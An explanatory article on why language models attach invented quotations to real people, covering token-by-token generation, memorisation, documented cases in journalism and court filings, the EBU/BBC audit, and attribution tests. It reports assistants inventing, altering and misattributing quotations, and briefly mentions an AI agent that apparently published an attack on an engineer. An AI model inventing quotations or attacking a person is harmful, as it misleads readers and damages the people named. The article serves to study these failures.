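# Why language models attach invented quotations to real people

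## What an invented quotation is and how a model comes to write one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft articles. The results often contain quotations, some of which are false because either nobody said or wrote the words, or someone other than the named person did. Here, *invented quotation* means either error.

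Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a model a *hallucination*. An invented quotation is one kind of hallucination. A summary of someone's views can be roughly right, but a quotation has to match a record word for word and name the right speaker. Calling a quotation "invented" doesn't mean the model wished to deceive. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes hallucinations from human misinformation on the grounds that research traces human falsehoods to bias, motivated reasoning or deceit, whereas a model produces them with no belief or aim.

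### Kinds of false quotation

Suppose a fictional hydrologist, Dora Quill, said one memorable sentence in a lecture: "A river keeps its own accounts, and it always collects." A model writing about her could go wrong in several ways.

A model could report that Quill warned, "Every dam is a promise made to a flood." If no source contains that sentence, it is a *fabricated quotation*. The model could instead write, "A river keeps its own books, and it always collects." This is an *altered quotation*, which changes the wording of a real statement but keeps the quotation marks. Or the model could reproduce the real statement exactly but credit it to Henrik Aas, a more famous colleague who is also imaginary. This is a *misattributed quotation*.

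A model may also put a paraphrase in quotation marks. If Quill spent most of the lecture arguing against new houses on flood plains, the model might write that she said, "Towns should stop building on flood plains." The wording is the model's, though without the quotation marks it would be a fair summary of her opinion. It is probably best to treat this as an extreme case of alteration, since it is based on a real statement, but a checker who searches the lecture for those words will find nothing and may well record a fabrication.

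Courts in libel cases have long had to decide how much alteration makes a quotation false. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered passages that the journalist Janet Malcolm had printed as the words of Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst. In one, Masson compares himself to an "intellectual gigolo". On the tapes, he described himself as "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" for important analysts to want his company, though Malcolm said that some of their conversations went unrecorded. The Court held that readers generally take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own. But it did not treat every change beyond grammar as a falsehood, because reporters have to edit speech to make it readable. A public figure who sues must show that the alteration materially changed the meaning.

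*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of software that looks for false citations in legal briefs, applies a stricter rule. It counts any quotation whose exact words don't appear in the cited case as a "verbatim misquote". The researchers made their test items by replacing one or two words of real quotations with near-synonyms. A program can apply this rule, which makes it suitable for studying models. But the rule treats a harmless slip the same as a reversal of meaning, and it doesn't catch an exact quotation taken out of context.

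### How a model writes

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes in all the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After the words "As Dora Quill once said," an opening quotation mark is a likely next token. After the mark comes perhaps "A" or "The" or "Every", and so on until a closing mark becomes likely. The quoted words are generated the same way as the rest of the text, because the opening mark doesn't trigger a search or switch the program from composing to copying.

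Because a model chooses its words partly by chance, it can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. In the first, *pre-training*, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in the model's network, called *weights*, to reduce the model's mistakes. The result is a *base model*.

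"Mistake" has an exact meaning here. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes of a lecture by Kalai, give the standard formula. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the loss is

−[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gave to the second token after the first. Pre-training lowers the average of this sum over the training texts. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds about 3. Every term compares a prediction with the token that in fact came next. No term records whether the sentence is true, or whether the person it names ever said it.

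A base model only continues text, so after a question it may write an answer or five more questions. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and penalising others. A rater could look up every quotation in an answer before approving it, but this is expensive, and Naboulsi (2026) argues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that most training and evaluation skips this step for citations.

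The sentence that Quill spoke and one that only sounds like her are both grammatical, concern rivers, and would fit a lecture on floods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that pre-training supplies examples of fluent text with no labels for true and false. A model can learn from such examples to close a quotation mark, because that pattern holds nearly everywhere, but it can't work out from any general pattern which of many fitting sentences Quill chose on a particular evening. OpenAI compares this to a program that must label photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, where skill at recognising animals doesn't help.

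A quotation is in one respect harder for a model to get right than a birthday, which has only 364 wrong values. If just two words would read naturally at each of 25 places in a sentence, there are more than 33 million plausible versions of that sentence, only one of which is on record.

The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two sentences, but the finished model may still represent them differently. Researchers have found signals inside models that partly track whether a name or a fact is familiar.

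### Why exact wording is demanding

A model can reproduce a recorded sentence by *verbatim recall* if training has fixed the sentence firmly enough in the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of an exact passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the correct tokens before it. If a model gets each token of a 25-token quotation right with probability 0.95, it reproduces the whole quotation with probability 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. At 0.99 per token, the figure is about 78%.

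| Chance of each token being right | 25 tokens all right | 50 tokens all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 27.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 97.5% | 95.1% |

An accuracy of 95% would be respectable in most tasks. Here it spoils nearly three quotations in four.

The table is a simplification, because tokens are neither independent nor equally hard to predict. Much of the difficulty may lie in the opening words. If the sentence appeared often in training, the model may give "accounts" a probability close to 1 after "A river keeps its own". A wrong word also changes the input to every later step, so one error can lead to others. The multiplication is exact only when it uses the true probability at each step, and these probabilities vary enormously between passages.

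Cooper and colleagues measured how much 14 models had memorised of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from the first few words. A model may also learn a sentence only in part. It will then fill the gaps with probable words, so we would expect it to produce an altered quotation.

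### Answering from memory and from documents

So far the model has been *answering from memory*, with no document to consult. Many assistants also use *retrieval*, in which software searches the web or an archive and places what it finds in the model's input. If the search succeeds, the input contains the words to quote, and the task is closer to copying than to recall.

This changes the kinds of error a model makes. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it, and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. A sentence that a model invents for Quill from memory is extrinsic. A model with the transcript of her lecture in its input could instead tidy her grammar, turn a reporter's summary into direct speech, or give her the words of the next speaker on the panel. The search can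 also fetch the wrong page or a false one. In one case that Shao describes, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' joke about bees powering computers as fact.

How accurately a model recalls facts from memory is a poor guide to how well it keeps to a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on each task separately. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on memory and 36.2% on the document task, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. The tests covered factual accuracy in general and the models date from 2025, but a quotation study that mixed the two settings would be hard to interpret.

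### Proposed causes and the evidence that bears on them

A model with no recorded words to quote could leave the quotation out or state that it has none, which researchers call *abstention*. There are several possible explanations for why it often does neither, and more than one may be true.

- The model may register a name as familiar, which makes an answer more likely than abstention, while holding none of that person's words.
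- It may hold both the words and the speaker but connect them wrongly, a failure of *binding*, the internal link between a person and what belongs to that person.
- The sentence may be so rare in the training text that the model never learned it.
- A *genre template*, the recurring pattern of a type of text, may call for a quotation at a certain point, as news stories do near the top, whether or not the model has a real one to supply.
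- Training and testing may reward a guess above an admission of ignorance.
- The false quotation may already stand in the training text, so that the model repeats it faithfully.

These explanations predict different errors. Faulty binding should produce real words attributed to the wrong speaker. If the model never learned the sentence, it should fabricate one. If the training text is at fault, better recall would make the problem worse. Invented references to academic papers are a partial analogy. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that recombine plausible surnames from the right field, and titles that closely paraphrase real ones. Rarity has a known limit as an explanation. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum rate of falsehood from facts that occur exactly once in the training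 data, but found no statistical reason for pre-training to cause errors about facts that tend to occur more often. They included references to books and articles among these more frequent facts, although models are notorious for inventing such references.

Cases from real use show that an error happens, and audits of many outputs estimate how often. Neither can isolate a cause, because investigators seldom know what the model was trained on.

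Controlled tests come closer to identifying a cause because the experimenter changes one thing and holds others fixed. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models attribute quotations less accurately for some groups of authors, matching the authors by number of Google results to rule out fame as the explanation. Naboulsi kept each model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabricated ones in post-trained models but lowered it in three of four base models. That pattern fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but instruction-following alone would also produce it. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

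To intervene directly on a model's workings, researchers look for a *feature*, a direction in the internal activity that represents a recognisable concept. They then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, which they call *steering*. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) steered features for known and unknown names and slightly shifted the model's yes-or-no answers about whether it knew them. Such a shift is good evidence that the feature plays a part in the behaviour, but steering does not show how many false quotations in ordinary use arise that way.

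A mathematical argument can set a minimum error rate for a whole class of models, whatever their internal design, but only under its assumptions, and it cannot identify the cause of a particular false quotation. The history of human misquotation documents false quotations that models may have learned from and shows which errors people make without language models. When a model makes the same error as people, it may have copied the error or made it independently. Researchers could tell which only by checking the training text or testing the model with quotations that were never in it.

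## Cases and audits: invented quotations found in real use

Most of the best-documented cases of false quotations from 2025 and 2026 began with a writer who already had notes, reports or a draft, not with someone asking a chatbot what a well-known person had said. The writer used an AI tool to work on this material, and words that nobody had said ended up in quotation marks. If the writers' accounts are right, a model can produce false quotations while handling text that someone has supplied, and gaps in its memory are only part of the explanation. But nearly all of these accounts come from people who had a mistake to explain, and some don't fit the quotations in question.

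### Editing, summarising and extracting

Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI is changing what people believe, in May 2026. Five days later, a reporter for *The New York Times* asked him for the source of a remark by an anonymous researcher at DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. Two days after that, the newspaper reported that the book contained invented quotations. According to Scientific American, Rosenbaum acknowledged more than half a dozen of them at the time. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) later put the number at 26, in a book with more than 400 citations.

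Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed its use in the acknowledgments. The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He says AI "fixed" some of the quotations during editing. Crude errors, such as dead links, were easy to catch, but some of the false quotations read smoothly enough to go unnoticed.

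A tool asked to improve a paragraph could plausibly alter a quotation by accident, since the request doesn't by itself exempt quoted text. That explanation is less convincing for the sentence that the book attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Rosenbaum accepts that she never said it, and he has since quoted her correctly and confirmed the wording with her. A tool may have rewritten a genuine remark of hers until nothing of it was left. But Rosenbaum also recalls that AI sometimes gave him quotations with no source, so the sentence could have been fabricated during the research. The successive drafts might show which happened, because if a tool altered a real quotation, the correct wording should appear in an earlier draft or in the notes.

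Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, wrote a newsletter while holding a fellowship at the publisher Mediahuis. Mediahuis suspended him in 2026 after the freelance journalist Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reproduces Vandermeersch's explanation. He said he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries, and presented as quotations what he should have presented as paraphrases. He added that some of the words reflected his own interpretation.

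One of Vandermeersch's posts, about an issue of the Review called Journalism 2050, doesn't fit this account. In it he quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists. CJR says none of them appeared anywhere in the project. The article's writer, who was one of the eight, does co-host the accompanying podcast but has found no trace of the quoted words there or elsewhere. Someone who works from an AI summary can mistake a paraphrase for a quotation, but only if the person said something to paraphrase. Either the tool had already added opinions that weren't in the source, or the words came from somewhere else.

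To identify the cause of an invented quotation, we need to know who added the quotation marks. If a model writes a fair paraphrase and the journalist puts it in quotation marks, the mistake is the journalist's, and people made that mistake long before language models existed. Part of Vandermeersch's explanation is that this happened.

*The New York Times* explained one of its own errors differently. On 14 April 2026 the newspaper quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* dates the correction to 1 May. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes the remark as an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation", and adds that the reporter should have checked what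 the tool returned. If the note is right, the tool supplied both the wording and the quotation marks. Such an error is hard to notice because the invented quotation matches the politician's known opinions.

A writer who tries to collect exact quotations can still publish invented ones. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, and an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on him. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh pointed out he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Ars Technica retracted the article two days after publishing it, and its *Editor’s Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The site later dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards. According to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, a digest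 of Futurism's story, Edwards had been working from bed with a fever and had tried to use an experimental tool, based on the coding assistant Claude Code, to help him "extract relevant verbatim source material".

### False quotations from real judgments

Court cases offer better evidence than newspaper corrections in two respects. A published judgment has a fixed text that anyone can search, so it is hard to dispute whether a quotation from it is real. A judge can also order the lawyer who used the quotation to explain where it came from.

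In *Noland v. Land* (2025), an employment case, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases existed, but the quoted words did not appear in them or anywhere else. The plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the judges that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then checked the results for errors with other AI platforms. He filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions, and the court ordered him to pay $10,000.

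The content of the false quotations is a clue to how they arose. The defendants had asked the trial court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. A first judge refused because they had given too little notice, and a second judge let them ask again, partly because the first refusal had been procedural. On appeal, the plaintiff's brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* as saying that the policy against repeated requests applies "even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". That wording rebuts the second judge's reason almost point by point, but the real *Schimmel* judgment never mentions summary judgment.

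The brief also objected that the defendants had obtained a postponement of the trial to ask again. In support, it quoted *Regency Health Services v. Superior Court* as condemning postponements that serve "procedural maneuvers". The real judgment doesn't deal with granting postponements.

These sentences fit the brief closely and bear no relation to the judgments, so the surrounding draft probably shaped their wording more than anything the model had stored about the cases. A model that had half-learned *Schimmel* would presumably have produced a distorted version of something in it. Mostafavi's draft may even have made the same claims as ordinary argument, with the tool then adding quotation marks and a case name. The judges also cited a bankruptcy court's remark that hallucinations are more likely where few or no authorities clearly satisfy the user's request. The remark fits the facts of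 *Noland*, in which the leading California decision went against the plaintiff, but it is a court's observation and nobody offered a measurement to support it.

Others besides Mostafavi have had false quotations enter their text during revision. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers court incidents up to mid-December 2025, lists false quotations as a frequent type. It also lists Grammarly among the tools involved, so even automated proofreading carries some risk.

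In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute about legal fees, a lawyer used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft and condense his arguments. The other side told the court in January 2026 that the brief contained fabricated quotations. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer then filed a corrected version, in which he removed the quotation marks but kept the sentences. This correction was inadequate because, even as paraphrases, the sentences misdescribed the cases.

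Explanations from lawyers need the same caution as those from journalists, and courts or regulators have sometimes tested them. In his first letter to the Delaware court, the lawyer blamed an oversight during a paralegal's check of the citations. He later accepted full responsibility. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that his false quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake, and didn't mention that he had used an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. This prosecutor hid his use of AI, but other users may be tempted to exaggerate its role, since blaming software does less harm to a reputation than admitting to invention. Chat logs and saved drafts would be much better evidence than these explanations of what the model received and returned.

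### Who noticed, and how many cases there are

Each of these cases came to light because someone happened to check. A reporter questioned Rosenbaum's quotations, and van den Bos looked into Vandermeersch's. Shambaugh recognised that the words in Ars Technica weren't his. For the Poilievre article, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Unpublished's repost of Michelle Cyca's article in *The Walrus*) credits a reader who replied to the reporter on social media the day after publication. The correction came more than two weeks later. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers appear to have learned of the fabrications only when the court raised them.

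Such cases are weak evidence of how often invented quotations appear. Fewer people can check a quotation if the speaker is dead, obscure or unlikely to see the article, and almost no one can if the speaker is anonymous. Press collections of mistakes don't establish frequency either. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for the trade magazine Press Gazette, gathers the main examples and includes false authors and undisclosed AI drafting as well as false quotations.

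Court decisions come closer to a systematic record. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database in April 2025 of decisions that deal with hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Most of the errors are citations of cases that don't exist, but Charlotin tags quotations separately. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 14 carry the tag "False Quotes", and five of those 14 involve no invented case or statute. In one of the five, the court disqualified a lawyer in Alabama from the case after he or she used ChatGPT and submitted four false quotations.

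In an earlier snapshot of Charlotin's page, from January 2026, the tag appears on ten of about 50 entries. If between a fifth and just over a quarter of all entries had the tag, the database would now contain about 450 to 650 decisions with false quotations. This is a rough guess because the two samples cover only a few weeks. The difference between them is too small to indicate a trend.

The total number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He may be right, but false quotations need not be falling at the same rate. A clerk can catch an invented case just by looking it up, but to catch a false quotation from a real case, someone has to open the judgment and search for the words. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal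 Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup tool that confirms whether a case exists but not whether it supports the point it is cited for. Lawyers who rely on such tools will remove invented cases but miss false quotations from real ones. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, reports that a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

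The database can't show which models are worst. Vaquill (2026), a seller of legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026 and found a named tool in only 117 of them. ChatGPT was named most often, in about 57, but it may simply have the most users. No one knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right, either. To measure an error rate, researchers have to start from a set of answers and check all of them, whether or not anyone has complained.

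### The broadcasters' audit of 2025

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised such an audit with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request for the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers. Where an answer contained a direct quotation, they judged whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker.

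Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Answers with a direct quotation | Share of those with significant quotation problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 290 (43%) | 20% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 311 (46%) | roughly 10%, together with ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 262 (39%) | roughly 10%, together with Perplexity |
| Copilot | 675 | 190 (28%) | 4% |
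| All four | 2,709 | 1,053 (39%) | 12% |

The joint figure for Perplexity and ChatGPT is the total minus the figures for the other two assistants. The 12% refers to answers, and an answer may contain several quotations, so the share of individual quotations that were false could be lower or higher. Among all answers, including those that quoted nobody, the rate is a little under 5%. Both rates combine fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations, which limits their use for testing explanations that predict one type but not another.

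The journalists decided what counted as "significant". They may have been strict, because the answers often drew on their own employers' work and came from products that compete with those employers for readers. But they also knew the material well enough to catch small changes that an outsider would miss. Gemini had about 58 bad answers to Copilot's 8, a gap too wide for differences in strictness to explain easily, since the same newsrooms rated both.

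These figures describe the assistants in mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and shouldn't be applied to the assistants of late 2026. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the EBU compared the BBC's answers from the two rounds. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems of any kind fell from 31% to 25%. Most of the improvement came from Gemini, which fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The comparison is loose because the first round used paid versions of some products, and it covers overall accuracy rather than quotations in particular.

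### Fabricated, altered and misattributed: the audit's examples

The examples are more informative about causes than the percentages are. When a BBC journalist asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included a section headed "Key Quotes". The section quoted a city council spokesperson as saying that the council had taken steps to support affected staff. Elsewhere, the answer quoted the trade union Unite as calling the pay changes an "assault on wages and working conditions". The BBC found neither quotation in the cited articles or anywhere else. Both are typical of what a council and a union say during a strike. The format may also have contributed, since a section headed "Key Quotes" would normally contain quotations.

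The third false quotation in that answer, attributed to Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, has a different history because the BBC had reported a real statement by her to the same effect. Her "savage pay cuts" became "drastic pay reductions", members who "can't afford" the cuts became members who "cannot withstand" them, and "no mitigation" became "without any compensation". The sum of £8,000 did not change. It is hard to see how a model could produce this without her statement, or a close report of it, to work from. It looks much more like a paraphrase inside quotation marks than a poorly remembered sentence, which would probably keep some of the original phrases and lose the figures early.

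Other quotations were altered less, though not always harmlessly. Perplexity reproduced a European Parliament statement on Türkiye but replaced the words "are not up for negotiation", which described the criteria for EU membership, with "remain unmet". This turned a statement of principle into a judgment about Türkiye. The answer also did not say whose statement it was.

Gemini quoted a satirical programme on Radio France about a gesture by Elon Musk and changed the wording. The presenter had said "c'était pas", dropping the "ne" as French speakers commonly do. Gemini wrote "ce n'est pas", which restores the "ne" and changes the tense, and added "non, non" at the end. Written French usually keeps the "ne", so a model strongly biased towards standard written French will tend to change a speaker's exact words even when it has them.

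ChatGPT attributed the phrase "stupid trade war" to Justin Trudeau, who was Canada's prime minister when the American tariffs he was criticising began. According to Radio-Canada's evaluator, Trudeau actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had also reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks, and the evaluator thought this was probably the origin of the mistake. If so, the reporters had mixed quotation with summary, and the model produced a false quotation just by moving their words "trade war" inside the quotation marks.

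In some cases, it is less certain that the quotation was fabricated. One Gemini answer included the claim that people describe the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". The German broadcaster ZDF didn't find the phrase in the cited source and concluded that it appeared to be invented. But a political commentator could plausibly have used it elsewhere. The test was whether a quotation matched its cited source, so a genuine quotation with the wrong link would also fail.

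The clearest misattribution concerned the minerals agreement between Ukraine and the United States. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, had called the deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly named Svyrydenko. The words were evidently somewhere in the model's training data or input, so the explanation that it had never learned them doesn't apply. A failure to bind the words to their speaker would produce exactly this error, but so would a general tendency to name the more famous of two plausible speakers, in this case Zelensky. The two explanations might differ in the model's internal activity, but neither an audit nor a traced case gives access to it.

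A link also doesn't prove that the model had the linked article in its input. When Gemini quoted the Radio France programme, it got most of the words right, but it linked to a video by the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of them. It must have taken the words from somewhere else. Without a record of what the search software fetched, an auditor can't tell whether the model miscopied a document, relied on memory or combined the two.

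Sourcing problems, including missing links and links that don't support the text, were the most common type of significant problem in the audit. They affected 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University identified a citation problem in how AI tools handle news, and CJR wrote in March 2026 that it was not improving. The BBC's two rounds suggest mixed progress, at least up to mid-2025. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity also improved, but Gemini's rate stayed near 47%.

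### Refusals

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, including extra questions that individual broadcasters had added. In the BBC's first round the figure was 3%, and 12 of the 13 refusals came from Gemini. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none in August 2025. NewsGuard links the change to the introduction of live web search and argues that false answers became more common as a result.

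The refusal figures cover only whole questions, so they don't show that the assistants invented quotations because they no longer abstained. An assistant can answer a question about a strike without quoting anyone, and about 61% of the rated answers contained no direct quotation. Leaving out a quotation is the kind of abstention that matters here, and it is harder to count. Copilot quoted least often and had the fewest bad quotations among those it gave, as would be expected if it left out the doubtful ones. It may also have quoted only from easier sources, or copied more accurately. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to control which words were available to the model and then see whether it quoted anyway.

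## Controlled tests: fame, frequency and recall of exact words

In a controlled test, researchers can take genuine quotations whose authors they know, remove the names and ask a model to supply them, whereas an audit is limited to the quotations an assistant happens to produce.

### From the words to a name

To study attribution bias, Berman and colleagues built a test called AttriBench from a corpus of 500,000 quotations. About 82% of the authors in the corpus are white and 64% are men. White men are also the best known, with about three times as many Google results on average as Black women. A model that correctly identified only famous authors would therefore look biased even if race and gender made no difference to its answers.

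To remove the effect of fame, the researchers measured each author's fame as the base-10 logarithm of the number of Google results for their name, and dropped anyone with fewer than 1,000 results. They then went through the Black women in random order, matched each with a Black man, a white woman and a white man of similar fame, and drew the same number of quotations from all four. They repeated this 100 times and kept the best run, which contains 7,964 quotations of 5 to 30 words by 2,968 authors. The average fame of the four groups differs by less than 0.002 on the logarithmic scale. A second set balances Asian, Black, Latino and white authors without regard to gender. The researchers checked 200 quotations by hand and found two with the wrong author, so errors in the recorded attributions can't explain much.

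The 11 models included GPT-5.1, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5. In a direct prompt, the researchers asked the model to identify the author of a quotation. In an indirect prompt, they asked only for a brief summary of the context in which it was written, so the model could answer without naming the author. They ran each prompt three times and switched off reasoning, the extra text that some models write before they answer, except in GPT-OSS-120B, where the lowest available setting was "low". The scores may therefore understate how well the same models could do if they were able to compare several candidates before answering.

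When asked directly, GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations in the set balanced by race and gender, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.7%. The models could do the task, since they were nearly always right when the researchers included the author's name in the input.

The low scores matter because the models usually named someone instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 8.9% of the quotations by white men, 11.2% by white women, 15.8% by Black men and 16% by Black women. The groups are the same size, so the overall rate is their mean, about 13%. GPT-5.1 named the wrong person in about 60% of cases. Berman and colleagues don't report this last figure, but it can be calculated from their tables, as can the equivalent figures for the indirect prompt and for other models.

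| Model and prompt | Right author | No author | Wrong author (calculated) | Share right among answers with a name (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 26.7% | 13% | 60% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13.0% | 58% | 29% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 11% | 67% | 25% |
| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16.4% | 34% | 49% | 25% |

With the indirect prompt, both models named someone much less often, but the names they gave were no more reliable. If the models had left out their lowest-confidence names, the rest should have been right more often. Whether an answer included a name seems to have depended more on the request than on what the model had learned. The comparison is imperfect because the scoring software looked for any author-like name, and a summary of context may mention someone other than the supposed author.

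Accuracy rose with fame in all the models, most steeply in the best ones. But gaps remained between groups of equal fame. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group, and accuracy was generally lowest for Black women. The researchers found little or no difference between the groups in how often quotations appear online with their authors' names. In all four groups, a typical quotation appeared with its author's name on roughly 30 to 36 pages.

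Berman and colleagues suggest that a model with no exact match may infer the author on the basis that "this is the type of quotation that [author] would have said". Such guesses will favour people whom the training text often presents as quotable, which might help to explain the remaining gaps. If so, the wrong names should cluster on a few much-quoted people. There is a similar pattern in *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built from false news stories written by models. Only 5% to 36% of the people cited in the stories were real, depending on the model, and those were mostly very prominent, such as Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California.

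Individual errors also look like guesses based on content. For *Bad Readers*, a 2024 essay in The New York Review of Books, the writer asked chatbots about a complaint from Richard Powers's then-new novel *Playground* about an "artificial nanny app". ChatGPT credited it to Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot*, and Gemini suggested *The Expanse* by James S. A. Corey. Another user had already been told that it came from Dave Eggers's *The Circle*. All three are real works of fiction in which technology matters greatly. ChatGPT also credited a sentence about planting "avenues of oaks" to Frederick Law Olmsted, who designed Central Park. The speaker was John J. Carty, an AT&T engineer talking about the telephone network.

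Models sometimes misattribute longer extracts too. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked three older open models who wrote 400-word passages from ten popular novels and plays. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 72% accuracy. Accuracy rose with how often a book's title appears in Wikipedia, but not with how often the book was downloaded from Project Gutenberg, the free library that supplied the texts. This makes sense if a model learns who wrote a book mainly from what other people write about it.

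The first version of the paper by Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) gives counts for each book. Mixtral named the right author for every sampled passage from *Pride and Prejudice* and *Great Expectations*. For three novels by Tobias Smollett, an eighteenth-century Scottish writer, it was right on 87 of 486 passages and named someone else on 381. Gemma-7B never named Smollett, but it named the wrong author on only 217 passages because it gave no author for the other 269. The number of false attributions therefore depends on how often a model names an author, as well as on how well it can identify the right one.

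### From a name to the words

In these tests, the model is given a quotation and has to name its source. When someone wants a quotation from Dora Quill, the model starts with the name and has to produce the words. It can identify a source from partial knowledge, such as a recognisable style or a half-remembered phrase, but it needs every word to quote someone accurately. A wrong answer in AttriBench is a misattributed quotation, whereas fabrication usually happens when the model has a name and must supply the words. The 60% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.1 would fabricate a quotation for a named person.

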